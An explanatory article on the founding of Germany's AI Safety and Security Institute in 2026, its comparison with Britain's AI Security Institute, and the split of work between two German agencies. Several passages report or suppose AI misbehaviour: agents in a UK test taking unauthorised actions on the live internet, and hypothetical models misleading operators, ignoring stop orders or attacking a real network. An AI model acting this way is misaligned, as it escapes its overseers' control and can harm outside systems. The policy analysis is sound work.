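# Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI)

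## The June 2026 decision and how it came about

Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) is a federal body that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models and advises the German government on both. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, a cabinet committee under the Chancellor, decided to create it. The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 under the name AISI Deutschland, as a joint effort of two existing agencies. Its permanent legal form, budget and full remit were still undecided that autumn.

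Bodies of this kind are called AI safety or security institutes (AISIs). Britain founded its own in 2023, and other states followed. An AISI tests advanced AI models and tells its government what they can do. It usually has no regulatory power, so it cannot ban a model or fine the developer. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and studies them mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations take place before a model's release, which requires the developer to grant the institute "pre-deployment access".

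German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety, so English-language reports call the same German body either an "AI Safety Institute" or an "AI Security Institute". In the German division of work, security means protection against attacks and misuse, and safety means that the model itself does no harm. The most serious safety concern is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct it.

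### What the National Security Council decided

The Council was less than a year old. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's coalition established it in August 2025 to pool the ministries' knowledge of national security, especially on questions that fall between internal, external, economic and digital security, according to the Federal Chancellery's *The National Security Council*. *Measures to counter hybrid threats* (2025) reports that the Council adopted a plan at its first meeting, in November 2025, to counter hybrid threats, which are hostile acts such as sabotage and hacking that stay below the level of open war. The government mainly had Russia in mind.

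Merz chairs the Council. The Bundesregierung's *Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2026), the Council's rules of procedure, lists nine other members: the ministers of finance, the interior, foreign affairs, defence, economic affairs, justice, digital affairs and development, and the head of the Chancellery. Germany's highest-ranking soldier and the heads of the federal intelligence services, the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police also attend. The president of the cybersecurity agency has no standing seat, but the Council can call in other agencies when the subject requires it.

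The Council can make final decisions on any matter that the constitution or a federal statute doesn't reserve for the whole government. That authority was enough to have two ministries build a joint body from their own agencies' staff. Only parliament can vote a budget or pass a founding statute, which is probably part of why the institute began as an arrangement between agencies and left its legal form for later. The Council can also meet in secret and classify its decisions up to the highest level, and the public learns of a decision only if the Council chooses to publish it. The public record for 8 June is a short government statement that does not show who argued for what.

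Government spokesman Stefan Kornelius announced the decision that Monday evening. The institute is to pool the capacity to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, as the news agency dpa reported in Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026). It is also to increase exchanges with comparable institutes abroad and work with international partners towards uniform standards for dealing with AI. The Council's agenda was narrower than the institute's task, covering the possible effects of advanced AI models on Germany's cybersecurity, according to osna.fm's *Germany Establishes AI Security Institute to Analyze Advanced Models*. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, the lawyers Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) also read the decision as mainly about cybersecurity.

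The statement's verb, *bündeln* (to pool), implies that the capacity already exists somewhere. The government was promising, at least to begin with, to bring scattered people together in one institute. It did not promise a large new laboratory.

The subheading of Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) wrongly said that the new institute would examine laws for times of crisis as well as assess AI risks. These laws secure the supply of essential goods and services to the population and the armed forces in an emergency. The Council decided to review them at the same meeting, but both agency reports list this as a separate decision. The plan for the review also gives the institute no role. On 1 July 2026 the government adopted *Eckpunkte zur Novellierung der Sicherstellungs- und Vorsorgegesetze* (2026), a paper of key points published by the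 Defence Ministry (BMVg). Under it the Interior Ministry coordinates the revision and each ministry reviews the laws in its own field, with the aim of getting the changes through cabinet by 2027. Most of these laws date from the Cold War, and the government expects to extend them to software and IT services.

### The ministries and agencies involved

The Federal Chancellery houses the Council's staff, who prepare its meetings and propose its agenda. The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (the Digital Ministry), a recently created department under Karsten Wildberger, leads on the institute jointly with Alexander Dobrindt's Interior Ministry.

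The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, two agencies below the ministries, supply the institute's staff. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency and reports to the Interior Ministry. It issues warnings, minimum standards and recommendations (Zinn, 2026, *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences*). Until June 2026 it was also the agency for AI security. The Federal Network Agency came to AI through regulation, as the central German authority for enforcing the EU AI Act. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, is the main supervisor of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

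The Council has little expertise to spare for a question like this one. Its staff unit has thirteen posts, plus liaison officers from the ministries. Meyer and Neumann (2026), in *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat*, call that far too small to produce an integrated assessment of the security situation, noting that the secretariat of Britain's National Security Council at times had up to two hundred people. Their criticism is not about AI, but it is relevant to the institute, because a unit of thirteen that also has to follow Russia and the Middle East cannot find out for itself what a new AI model can do. Someone else has to supply that knowledge in a form ministers can use.

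### The promise made in Seoul

The idea of a German institute dates from May 2024, when Germany, nine other countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration at an international AI summit in Seoul. In an attached Statement of Intent on AI safety science, the signatories undertook to support the development of AI safety institutes and to foster networks between them. The statement describes the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance on the safety of commercially and publicly available AI systems. Pralle and colleagues treat the June 2026 decision as the fulfilment of this statement.

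The Seoul commitment bound Germany very little legally, since a statement of intent is not a treaty, but German advocates of an institute used it to press the government. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the association of Germany's digital industry, cites the commitment early in its case for an institute.

The modest wording is also out of date, because a mandate for systems already on the market leaves out finished but unreleased models, which concern a security council most. Pralle and colleagues note that in later statements the German government went further than Seoul in another respect, by asking the institute to evaluate the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks.

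In the two years after the Seoul summit, Germany took part in international work through an existing agency, the BSI. For example, the BSI sent representatives to a meeting on common AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. Germany had no institution whose main job was this work.

### Kira's argument for a national institute

In March 2025, while parties in Berlin were negotiating a new coalition, the think tank Kira argued that only Germany and Italy were still missing from the international network of AI safety institutes. Kira is a small non-profit company whose full name translates as Centre for AI Risks and Impacts. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira asks the federal government to create such an institute on the international pattern, so that the state itself knows more and can do more about AI. The body would be an independent scientific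 institute, not a regulator, and would deal with AI-supported threats to national security.

Kira wanted the institute to have a narrow mandate with at most three core aims: spotting new trends in AI early and working out what they mean for policy, advising the federal government on AI and national security, and doing its own technical research on threats that AI makes possible. The mandate would exclude the social consequences of AI in general.

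The institute's aims depend on one another. Good advice on national security requires knowledge of the latest AI models, and that knowledge goes out of date within months, so the institute has to keep monitoring them. Monitoring from outside means relying on what developers choose to publish about their own products, so the institute also needs its own technical researchers. They can check what a developer or foreign partner says about a model before the government acts on it. The restriction to national security is also practical, because reporting on jobs, schools and copyright as well would stretch scarce specialists across too many subjects.

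The remark about Germany and Italy is the weaker part of the case. The existence of institutes in other countries shows that the idea is respectable, but not that Germany needs one. The European Union was also a member of the network, through the AI Office, so Germany was already indirectly represented. Anyone arguing for a national institute therefore has to explain why the AI Office is not enough.

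Pralle and colleagues make a fairly good case that Germany needs its own capacity alongside the EU's AI Office. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Office supervises the duties of model developers across the Union, and the AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a significant impact on the Union market as a whole. A model might pose a particular danger to German power grids or ministries without posing a systemic risk in that sense. They add that until Germany has its own capacity, it depends on what partner institutes abroad are willing to share.

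A group of researchers proposed a broader institute in October 2025. Neither their proposal nor the narrower one led to a decision at the time.

### What Claude Mythos changed

In spring 2026, concern about a single AI model brought a specialists' proposal to the cabinet. The American developer Anthropic warned that its new Claude Mythos could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems, and it delayed the release for that reason, the news agency dpa reported in *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Vulnerabilities are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in or take control. Finding serious ones in well-tested systems used to take skilled people a lot of time, and the scarcity of such people was itself a protection.

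A model that can find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. It matters a great deal who gets it and when, because a company that learns of a flaw first can repair it, while a criminal or foreign intelligence service can exploit it until somebody notices. The German government at first had no access to Mythos, though the BSI was in contact with Anthropic.

The idea of a German institute gained wider attention through a public debate over whether attackers might use the Mythos model against the country's financial system, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Banks were an obvious concern because they use much of the same software and are connected through shared payment systems, so a single unknown flaw in a common component could expose many of them at once. The debate was about possible attacks rather than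 ones that had taken place.

On 7 May 2026 the KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, sent out a letter titled *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026) ("European AI cyber-sovereignty"). The association warned that AI models as offensive cyber weapons were no longer a future scenario, and that German and European security policy was paying them too little attention. It cited tests by the British institute in which Mythos carried out long chains of attack on a simulated company network by itself, and complained that Europe had no access to the model.

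German companies were relying on a British government report to warn German politicians about an American model, and no German body had published anything comparable that they could cite. This reliance on a foreign report may have done more than the wording of the letter to persuade ministers that Germany needed a testing institute.

In its lobby register entry, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), KI Bundesverband calls for a national body to prepare Germany for AI-supported cyberattacks. It also wants Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for detecting, analysing and repelling such attacks. Its members are among the companies that might sell those systems, which is a reason to judge its proposals separately from its warning. That interest is no reason to dismiss the warning, which rests on the British tests and not on the association's word.

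Bitkom's June paper makes the case in terms closer to the National Security Council's own work. It treats the new cyber capabilities of Mythos as proof that progress in AI directly affects Germany's national security, and says the country is poorly prepared. One reason it gives is that the federal government has no *Lagebild* (a police and military term for a situational picture) detailed enough to show what frontier models can do and with what effects. The government created the Council partly to produce a common picture of the situation, so Bitkom was in effect pointing to a gap in the Council's own work.

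Wildberger confirmed the connection to Mythos the day after the decision. He said the institute should gather "top expertise from world-leading experts" to test new models such as Mythos quickly and to advise the government, and he named the British institute as the template. His mention of Mythos by name is strong evidence that the Council had it in mind.

Mythos explains the timing of the decision and its slant towards cybersecurity much better than it explains the idea of an institute. The Seoul commitment was already two years old, Kira had published its case more than a year before, and other countries had shown that such an institute could work.

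### The objection that the BSI already did this work

The decision was mostly well received. In a press statement on 9 June, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management said Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France (Bitkom, 2026). One reasonable objection was that Germany already had an agency for this. *Germany establishes independent AI Security Institute*, a short item on the news aggregator PulseAugur, relays a German comment that begins "new body, old structures" (translated) and points out that the BSI was already handling many of the institute's tasks.

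The objection rests on undisputed facts. In its report of 8 June, dpa also wrote that the BSI had been carrying out tasks in this field. The BSI had led the government's work on AI security, represented Germany at the meeting in Seoul, and was the agency talking to Anthropic. A new institution costs money, takes time to build, and competes with the existing one for the same few specialists. Each additional body in a crowded field also makes it harder to know who must act in an emergency. If the BSI had too few people for the job, giving it more staff would have been the cheapest remedy.

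Supporters of the institute can respond that, with the BSI in charge, Bitkom still found that the government had no adequate picture of frontier models. But Bitkom is a lobby group with a proposal to promote, and the problem might only have been that the BSI was short of staff, so the finding alone doesn't justify a separate body.

Part of the justification for the institute is that its remit would be broader than the BSI's, which is information security. Under the German proposals, the institute would also examine loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, such as whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. No cybersecurity agency has the staff for that, and it would be odd to turn one into a centre for biological risk.

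The other part concerns trust. The BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security, and a developer who shows an institute an unreleased model wants to be confident that nothing it reveals will be used against it in a later proceeding. Pralle and colleagues argue that an institute within such an authority may struggle to get the confidential access its work depends on. The industry associations want a research mandate clearly separate from the existing enforcement bodies for the same reason. The industry has an obvious interest in a tester that cannot punish anyone, but the argument holds whatever the motive, because developers can refuse access when it is voluntary.

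The dispute is mainly about what the BSI lacked. A new institute was the wrong remedy if the BSI was only short of staff, but more staff would not have helped if it lacked developers' confidence or a remit beyond cyberattacks.

The objection still partly applies to what the government set up in the summer of 2026. For the first phase, it formed what it calls a nucleus (*Nukleus*) of staff from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, with the BSI responsible for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The new institute therefore began with existing structures, and the Federal Network Agency is also the authority that enforces the AI Act in Germany. The argument for independence applies to the permanent institute, which at that point the government only intended to create.

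### From the decision to the launch

In June the government announced little beyond the institute's purpose. The two lead ministries would set it up as a virtual body, with a permanent site to follow, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026). "Virtual" meant that staff would stay at their agencies and work together from there. The institute could therefore start quickly, because it didn't need a new law or a rented building first.

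The Council discussed AI again on 6 July, along with the war in Ukraine, ahead of a NATO summit in Ankara (*Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Ukraine und KI*, 2026). When members of the Bundestag asked that month about the institute's long-term legal structure, the government replied that it could not yet give details.

The nucleus was already at work by early August, weeks before the formal launch at the end of the month, according to a spokesperson for the Digital Ministry. The spokesperson said the institute was being built up step by step and that talks with the British and French institutes and the EU AI Office had begun. On 28 August, *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the institute would be based in Berlin. It opened there three days later without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut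 geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

The institute opened quietly, with much about it still undecided. The government promised to expand its capacity and the range of subjects it covers in a second phase, but did not specify how far. Wählisch wrote on 3 September that the contest between German cities to host the institute mattered far less than three open questions: what it may do, how it fits in with existing authorities, and what happens if its staff find a grave danger in a model.

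The main dates are these:

- May 2024: Germany endorses the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety institutes.
- March 2025: Kira calls for a German institute.
- August 2025: The Merz government establishes the National Security Council.
- October 2025: A group of researchers proposes an institute with a broader design.
- Spring 2026: Anthropic delays the release of Claude Mythos, and a debate about attacks on banks begins in Germany.
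- 7 May 2026: The KI Bundesverband warns of AI models as cyber weapons.
- 8 June 2026: The National Security Council decides to create the institute.
- 9 June 2026: Digital Minister Wildberger names the British institute as the model.
- July 2026: The government tells parliament that it cannot yet give details of the permanent legal structure.
- Early August 2026: The Digital Ministry confirms that the nucleus is working.
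- 31 August 2026: AISI Deutschland formally starts work in Berlin.

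## The British institute taken as the model

Wildberger named Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as the template. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the government assembled to find out what the most capable models could do. That November, Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. On its website, UK AISI calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

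In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government, which had inherited the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute and kept the abbreviation AISI. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

### A start-up inside a ministry

For most of its existence the institute has been a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it is not a separate legal entity. Bitkom describes it as a kind of high-performance technology start-up within government, with little bureaucracy and competitive salaries, and says other departments now regularly ask it for advice.

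In 2026 the institute probably moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. The government's central website, GOV.UK, lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. The institute's own website still placed it in the science ministry in October and November, but that was probably out of date. On 23 September the Cabinet Office and Prime Minister Andy Burnham jointly issued the announcement *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also became security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce. In late November the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed a public letter to Burnham, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

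Bitkom wants to attach the German institute to the Digital Ministry, roughly the counterpart of the British science ministry. If UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the closer German equivalent would be the Chancellery.

UK AISI has no regulatory power. In the March 2026 written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament that the institute's role was to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks, make their evaluation more rigorous, and work with companies to assess and manage them. As Wählisch points out, the institute may discover a dangerous capability, but it cannot necessarily make the developer strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for more tests.

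### Budget, staff and computing power

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, backed by long-term commitments. Bitkom converts this to a little over €76 million, and the German proposals use this figure as their benchmark.

The £66 million figure will soon be out of date. On 23 October 2026, ahead of its annual budget, the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is part of a larger package, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a way to spread the benefits of AI, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. The package also includes £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab. The institute's new money may cover several years, so it can't simply be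 added to the £66 million. Still, a German institute with the British budget of mid-2026 could be well behind the British one by the time the Bundestag approved the money.

Bitkom put the staff at over 250 in mid-2026. The institute's own figure of "100+" covers only technical staff. The others work on policy, strategy and operations, and the institute says these teams have experience from the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. Divided among 250 people, £66 million comes to about £260,000 each, which has to pay for everything the institute does, including salaries.

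UK AISI also pays better than the rest of the civil service, as Pralle and colleagues note. It competes with AI companies for staff and could not hire most of the people it wants on a normal government pay scale. Bitkom, however, expects top specialists to come mainly for the mission, the speed of work and the technical quality, provided the pay is not too far below what they could earn elsewhere.

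The institute also has priority access to state computing power. It cites "over £1.5 billion of compute", the processing capacity needed to run and study large models. This figure is the combined value of two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, which the institute shares with other researchers. Priority is valuable when a developer offers access to a model for only a short time before release.

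### Why observers think it worked

Bitkom attributes most of the British institute's success to early hiring. In its first eleven weeks, the taskforce recruited leading international researchers and experts from major AI companies. Bitkom argues that the reputation of the technical leadership and founding team determines who else will apply, so it wants Germany to find an internationally respected technical director first.

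Sunak's support made hiring easier. According to Bitkom, he personally helped recruit the first specialists. Someone leaving a well-paid job at an AI company for an unknown government unit would reasonably wonder whether the unit would last and whether anyone would listen to it, and the prime minister was best placed to reassure them on both.

The institute then published research at a level rare for government units. Its staff have presented many papers at the leading AI conferences and published a study in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. According to Bitkom, this research gives the institute its credibility with developers, who voluntarily let it examine unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise. The institute has also signed a research agreement with the British-based developer Google DeepMind. Pralle and colleagues cite its attractive location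 and its scientific mandate, clearly separate from regulation, as further advantages.

UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that took part in the release of Claude Mythos, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, an article from CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI.

There is good evidence that UK AISI attracts skilled people and gets early access to important models. It is much harder to tell which part of the British approach was responsible, because Britain adopted every part at once and there is no second case to compare it with. Timing must have helped, and Germany cannot copy that as it could a pay rule. In the summer of 2023, few other governments were trying to hire such people, and developers who feared regulation had a reason to cooperate with a friendly tester.

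Bitkom measures success by access, publications and reputation. These are reasonable goals for a research institute, but they don't show whether its work made any model safer.

### Whether Germany's institute follows the British one

Much of the coverage says that DE-AISI follows the British model. *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*, an article on the German AI news site The Decoder, attributes to the lobby group Bitkom the view that DE-AISI is explicitly modelled on UK AISI. But the sentence it quotes from Bitkom is a recommendation to the government: "A DE-AISI should follow the British model". That recommendation is poor evidence of what the government plans, and the same Bitkom paper describes important design questions as still open.

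A dpa report of Wildberger's remarks on 9 June provides better evidence, describing the new body as "modelled on the British institute". The phrase is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the agency's summary rather than the minister's wording. The same day, Euro Security called the British institute only "a possible model".

Ministers looked to Britain in June but did not commit to the British design. By the launch on 31 August, the official description referred more broadly to international examples as a starting point and said Germany would shape the institute independently to suit its own needs, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The government may have wanted to avoid an unfavourable comparison with Britain's institute while its own was still new, or it may have had a different design in mind.

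A comparison of the two bodies is more informative than the slogans:

| | UK AISI | DE-AISI in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science ministry according to its own website, Cabinet Office according to GOV.UK | Digital Ministry and Interior Ministry jointly |
| Legal form | Unit of a ministry | No form of its own yet; two agencies cooperate |
| Staff | Over 250 by Bitkom's count, more than 100 of them technical | Staff of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency; no number given at the launch |
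| Budget | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | No figure given at the launch |
| Remit | Research on the risks of advanced AI; developing and testing countermeasures | Testing advanced models, at first for cyber risks and loss of control; advising the government; a wider remit to follow |
| Powers | None over developers | None over developers, though both agencies behind it have enforcement powers |
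| Start-up method | New team with prominent outside hires and the prime minister's help | Nucleus of existing agency staff, with expansion in a second phase |

Germany has copied the basic idea of a technical body that tests frontier models for the government and leaves regulation to others. why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) repeats a description of the German institute as a "think and do tank", which would suit UK AISI quite well. The choice of Berlin also follows the British example, intentionally or not. Pralle and colleagues cite UK AISI's London office to illustrate why an advisory body should be close to the ministries.

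Germany set up its institute differently from Britain. The British government recruited a new team and let it build the organisation, while the German government asked two existing organisations to supply the team. This was quicker and safer, but if Bitkom is right that the first hires determine the quality of later ones, Germany has postponed recruiting a new team, the step that mattered most in Britain.

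UK AISI has one parent department at a time, whereas the German institute has two ministries above it and two agencies inside it, although Bitkom had asked for one clear lead so that the institute could decide quickly. Both agencies also have enforcement powers, while UK AISI does not sit inside an enforcement authority.

Germany has not yet decided the institute's budget, pay rules or permanent legal form, the features that Bitkom and Pralle et al. admire most in the British case. Both favour a GmbH, a limited liability company that the federal government would own. UK AISI is part of a ministry and was still able to pay more and hire faster, but German rules generally prevent federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Germany may therefore need a different legal form to match Britain's pay and hiring.

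### Doubts about the model

The next government can easily redirect a body inside a ministry. Wählisch's example is the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch argues that an institute's research priorities, relations with companies and choice of risks to study can all change with its mission.

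The US administration changed the institute's name and focus without closing it or waiting for Congress to pass a law. There is less evidence that the scientific work suffered, since the centre went on testing models under its new name. Many German supporters also want their own institute to focus more on national security. The danger is that a government could steer staff away from a subject because the findings were unwelcome, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

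Britain's experience is more reassuring. Sunak's government founded the institute, Starmer's renamed it and narrowed its focus, and Burnham's has promised it more money, so it has survived a change of governing party and another change of prime minister. But the renaming also shows a government deciding which risks matter, and Narayan's answer to parliament mentions the country's economic growth as well as managing risk. An institute with both aims could come under pressure when a finding is bad for business.

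The German institute has no more legal protection than these two had. It rests on a decision of the National Security Council, which a later Council could quickly change. Wählisch recommends stable funding, public research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. He accepts that decisions about acceptable risk should remain political, and wants to protect only the scientific results from the ministry's preferences. Making the institute a GmbH (limited company) would not be enough, because the federal government, as sole owner, could still instruct its managers. The protection would have to be written into a statute or the company's articles.

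Another doubt concerns the institute's lack of power, which has become disputed in Britain, though German supporters count it among the model's strengths. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. She credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but describes its path as delicate. Wählisch sees a built-in conflict, since an institute that criticises a developer too strongly may lose access to that developer's next model.

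This objection has less force in Germany than in Britain. Britain is outside the EU AI Act, so a British finding cannot trigger enforcement under it. In Germany, the EU AI Office can act under the Act against the developer of a general-purpose model, so the institute does not need powers of its own if its findings reach the Office. It is still unsettled whether they will. If Britain does give its institute powers, Germany will have copied a design that Britain has abandoned, though the design may suit Germany better than it suited Britain.

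UK AISI's technical record is also imperfect. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute itself discovered and disclosed the incident.

Some German researchers doubt that the country needs a British-style centre. A group from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the cybersecurity centre CISPA and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg has drawn up a detailed concept for a German AI Safety Institute. One of its members, Kevin Baum, warns in the CERTAIN article against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation. According to Wählisch, DFKI researchers also want the remit to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in fields such as employment and healthcare. That would take the institute far from the British focus on security.

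Baum's warning applies to Germany because its AI and security researchers are spread over Saarbrücken, Darmstadt, Munich and several other cities. A new institute that recruited as aggressively as the British one did would take many of its staff from these places. That might still be worthwhile, since a loose network of professors would struggle to respond in time when a developer offers a model for two weeks of testing. But the British institute relied heavily on hiring from AI companies, and Germany has far fewer frontier developers to hire from. Unless a German institute built on the same model could attract specialists from abroad, it would mostly relocate expertise already in the country.

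## What the institute is to do and how two agencies share the work

In June 2026 the government had promised little more than a place to pool knowledge about advanced models. When AISI Deutschland started work on 31 August 2026, the government named the institute's tasks, divided the work between two agencies and announced a later expansion. According to Fame Systems, it did not say how many people the institute would employ or what it would cost, and neither ministry had answered a question about this by the next day.

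### The tasks named at the launch

The most concrete task is the technical evaluation of highly capable AI models. The government left the methods open, but Bitkom had already set out what this work should include. Testers would measure what a model can do, try to break its safeguards (red-teaming), study how people could misuse it, and look for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear without anyone having planned them. Bitkom also wants the results to be reproducible by other teams, which is sensible if ministers are going to base decisions on them.

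The institute will also analyse how advanced models affect security, which requires knowledge of Germany as well as of the models. If a test shows that a model can find serious flaws in a common type of server software, for example, the government has to know which hospitals, banks and ministries run that software and how fast they can repair it. The BSI routinely deals with such questions, which is probably the best reason for including it.

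Advising the government is a separate task. Ministers want the institute to identify risks early, develop evidence-based policy options, and assess AI developments abroad. Pralle and colleagues expect this to involve regular assessments that several ministries can use, quick analyses when a risk changes suddenly, and discussions that may include classified material. Bitkom proposes that the institute send its regular reports to the Digital Ministry, the Chancellery, the Interior and Defence Ministries, and the National Security Council. The Council probably needs them most because its staff unit has only thirteen people.

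The government also wants the institute to build German expertise in AI safety and the capacity to cooperate with others. Cooperation depends on expertise, because a foreign institute has little reason to discuss unpublished results with people who cannot check them or offer anything in return.

The remaining task is to pass security findings to business and civil society. Pralle and colleagues list this among the ways the launch announcement went beyond the June decision, which concerned advice to the state. It could be very useful, because private companies run much of Germany's power supply and many of its banks, and they can only prepare for a new kind of attack if somebody tells them about it. It is also hard to do well, because a detailed warning about what a model can do may help attackers too, and a developer that has shown the institute an unreleased model will expect discretion.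 The government has promised a "structured transfer" of findings but seems not to have decided who will receive what, or how soon.

The government also wants the institute to evaluate the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and to strengthen Germany's digital sovereignty, roughly the country's ability to use and control digital technology without depending on others. These two aims are less clearly the job of a testing institute. Although it is an industry association, Bitkom had advised against mixing tasks in this way. It wants other parts of government to handle AI competitiveness and data centre construction, and to consult the institute when they need technical help. It argues that an institute with a few well-defined tasks is harder for politicians to capture.

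Bitkom is right about the danger, but the institute cannot avoid some work on opportunities. A test of how well a model finds software flaws measures its value to both defenders and attackers, and reporting only half of the result would be strange. But if the institute also had to judge whether a model is good for German exports, a minister who wanted to promote a product could press its staff to play down the danger.

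Bitkom considers it essential that the institute research and develop technical safeguards as well as test them, as UK AISI does. This task does not appear in accounts of the launch. The government may have meant to include it under building expertise, or it may have left it for later. An institute that only tests safeguards can report that one fails, but it can offer a developer less help in fixing it.

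### From cyberattacks to loss of control

In June the Council had been concerned with cybersecurity, but by the launch at the end of August, loss of control had become nearly as prominent. The Digital Ministry cited recent publications on AI safety incidents and said that the risks of losing control were becoming more concrete. It warned that very capable models could threaten the digital environment and the resilience of the economy, society and democracy.

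According to why.berlin, Interior Minister Dobrindt said that AI had to remain controllable even as Germany tried to keep up with its rapid progress. The summary of heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) presents this as the institute's motto. Digital Minister Wildberger instead stressed the need for an institute that could move as fast as the technology. The two aims can conflict when a model needs a long examination and its developer is about to release it.

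The government described AISI Deutschland as an "analytical and operational" centre of expertise and said it was not a regulator. "Operational" could mean that the staff run tests themselves instead of only reading other people's reports, or that they would help to deal with an attack. Bitkom wants to exclude helping with attacks and limit the institute to recognising dangerous developments early. The BSI already helps to defend against cyberattacks, so a second emergency service would add confusion and take testers away from their work.

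### How the BSI and the Federal Network Agency divide the work

In the first phase, the institute consists of a "virtual" core of staff at two agencies. The BSI is responsible for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The Interior Ministry and the Digital Ministry therefore share political responsibility, according to Fame Systems. Both agencies examine leading AI models, mainly for cyber risks and increasingly for loss of control.

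On the security side, the BSI would examine whether a new model can find and exploit software flaws, and whether an attacker can remove the safeguards meant to prevent this. On the safety side, the Federal Network Agency would examine what the model does when nobody is attacking or misusing it, for example whether it misleads its operator or continues a task after being told to stop. The agencies then have to combine their results into one piece of advice, because a minister would find it hard to act on two separate assessments of the same model.

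Many of the most serious cases involve both halves of this division. An AI agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. If an agent is supposed to attack a practice network and then attacks a real one, its skill at hacking is a security problem and its disregard of the limits is a safety problem. Wählisch describes a similar case at UK AISI in July 2026, when agents in a cyber test took unauthorised actions on the live internet. If two German teams each studied only their own half of such an incident, they could easily miss how the halves were connected.

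Other dangers do not fit this division. Helping someone make a pathogen is misuse, which the German definition places under security, so it would fall to the BSI. But why.berlin, summarising the government's information, describes the BSI's part as cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency's as safety "more broadly", so the Federal Network Agency might be responsible instead. Neither agency is an obvious place for biologists to work. This gap does little harm while the institute concentrates on cyber risks and loss of control, but it will matter as soon as the government adds biological or chemical weapons to the institute's work.

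The agencies also have different backgrounds. The BSI has long experience with attacks on computer systems and was already in contact with Anthropic about Mythos. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) is best known for regulating electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, and came to AI as an enforcer of the AI Act. It says it supports AI innovation in two main ways (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). One is a regulatory sandbox, where mainly small and medium-sized companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision. The other is an AI Service Desk, which helps companies and public bodies apply the Act.

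This work is useful, but it is very different from testing whether a frontier model would deceive its operators. Loss of control is perhaps the least settled field of AI testing, and the government has assigned it to the Federal Network Agency, which has less experience than the other agency in testing software for hidden dangers. Unless the Federal Network Agency has recruited or borrowed specialists, the safety half of the institute will at first depend heavily on what partners abroad have learned.

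Shared responsibility helps the institute politically because neither ministry can easily treat it as its own, and both have a reason to support it in budget discussions. Sharing responsibility would become a disadvantage if the agencies disagreed about a model, or if the ministries wanted different things from the same finding. Accounts of the launch do not name a person or office that would settle such disagreements.

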